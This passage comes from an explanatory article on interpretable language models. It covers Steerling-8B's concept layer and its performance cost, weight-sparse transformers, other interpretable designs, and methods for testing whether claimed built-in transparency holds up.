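To measure the effect on performance, they trained two kinds of language model with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as the model grows. An earlier study, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), reached the same conclusion. On a chart of error against computing power, the lines with and without the layer were nearly parallel.

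The fixed cost is well supported for small models, but it is harder to confirm at 8 billion parameters. The small models predicted that Steerling-8B would have a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2.61, and the actual figure was 2.72. Guide Labs compares the full-sized model with other developers' models, which differ from it in much more than the concept layer:

| Model | Average of seven tests | Average of six tests after instruction training |
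|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used 2 to 16 times more computing power. Madsen and colleagues put Steerling-8B within about 10% of the other models' average, which matches the first column, where its score of 51.6 is 11% below their average of 57.8. In the second column, the gap is 26%.

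Some of this gap is unrelated to transparency. Madsen and colleagues admit that they hid too many words late in training, which lowered the model's scores on tests of knowledge, and that they included too little mathematics and code. A second training stage repaired much of the damage. Measuring how much of the remaining gap the concept layer causes would require a comparison with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without that layer.

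All these models are much less capable than frontier models. Steerling-8B scores 46.4% on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing would give 25%. OpenAI reported 86% for GPT-4 in 2023. Steerling-8B shows that a concept layer can work in a useful small model, but expecting one to work as well in a model that writes software or proves theorems is still an extrapolation.

### Making the whole calculation easier to follow

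Researchers at OpenAI have tried to make the earlier steps readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models with most weights forced to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task. One task was to end quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that began it. A person can follow every step the remaining parts carried out. They first detected a quotation mark and whether it was single or double, then copied that information to the end of the text.

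This gives a much fuller explanation than a concept layer, but has greater drawbacks. Making the weights sparser reduced the models' abilities. Larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling-8B has hundreds of times as many parameters.

Swamy, Frej and Käser called for more work on interpretable networks in *The Future of Human-Centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations* (2025). They object mainly that post-hoc explainers disagree about the same prediction. One of their proposed designs selects a few groups of features for each case and ignores the others. The lender's network might use an applicant's debts and payment history but not her employment. She could be sure that her employment played no part in the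 prediction itself, though it might have influenced which groups the network selected. It could still be unclear how the network used her debts.

Madsen and colleagues describe two other designs, which base the explanation on words or examples. Backpack language models give each word several readable senses. PRISM builds a prediction from prototypes that each represent a group of similar training examples. Both are much smaller than Steerling-8B.

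### Testing a claim of built-in transparency

A reviewer can start by writing down what should happen when a concept is edited, and then edit it. In the lender's bottleneck, lowering "unstable income" from 0.8 to 0.1 should reduce the total by 1.4. If the total falls by only 0.5, the model is also getting the information from somewhere else.

In Steerling-8B, changing a concept's contribution at the last step changes the next token's score by exactly that amount, as a matter of arithmetic. Testing whether an edit changes what the model writes is more informative. Guide Labs did this by adding a concept to the model's activations while it wrote 128 tokens. A language model then graded the text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it was written.

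| Method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Editing, before the second training stage | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Editing, after the second training stage | 1.25 | 1.06 |

At first, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. The split of each score was already exact, so an exact split doesn't guarantee that the concepts work as controls. The second stage included training the model to respond to such edits, and both grades improved. But the writing was still much worse than what a simple prompt had produced with the earlier version.

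The reviewer should also measure the effect of the leftover, which bypasses the concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the leftover from the trained model had only a small effect on several tests, which is good evidence that the finished model doesn't depend on it much. However, when the researchers trained a smaller model without the leftover, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, was about 31% instead of 36%. The leftover therefore seems to matter more during training than afterwards. Removing the unnamed concepts from the trained model as well would show how well it works with the named ones alone, which the combined 87.6% figure doesn't measure.

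A small average share for the leftover can also be misleading. Suppose the named concepts add 10 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 9, and the leftover adds 1. By Guide Labs' measure, the leftover's share is 1/20, or 5%. But the final score is 2, and half of it comes from the leftover. A reviewer should also count how often removing the leftover changes the model's answer.

Neither test checks the step from the input to the concepts, where leakage occurs. To check it, the reviewer has to change the input and watch the concept scores. Two bank statements with the same deposits and different addresses should get the same score for "unstable income". Two with the same address should get different scores if one shows regular deposits and the other irregular ones. This test treats the first part of the network as a black box, much as a post-hoc explainer does, but the reviewer can choose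 a few specific questions whose answers are easy to check.
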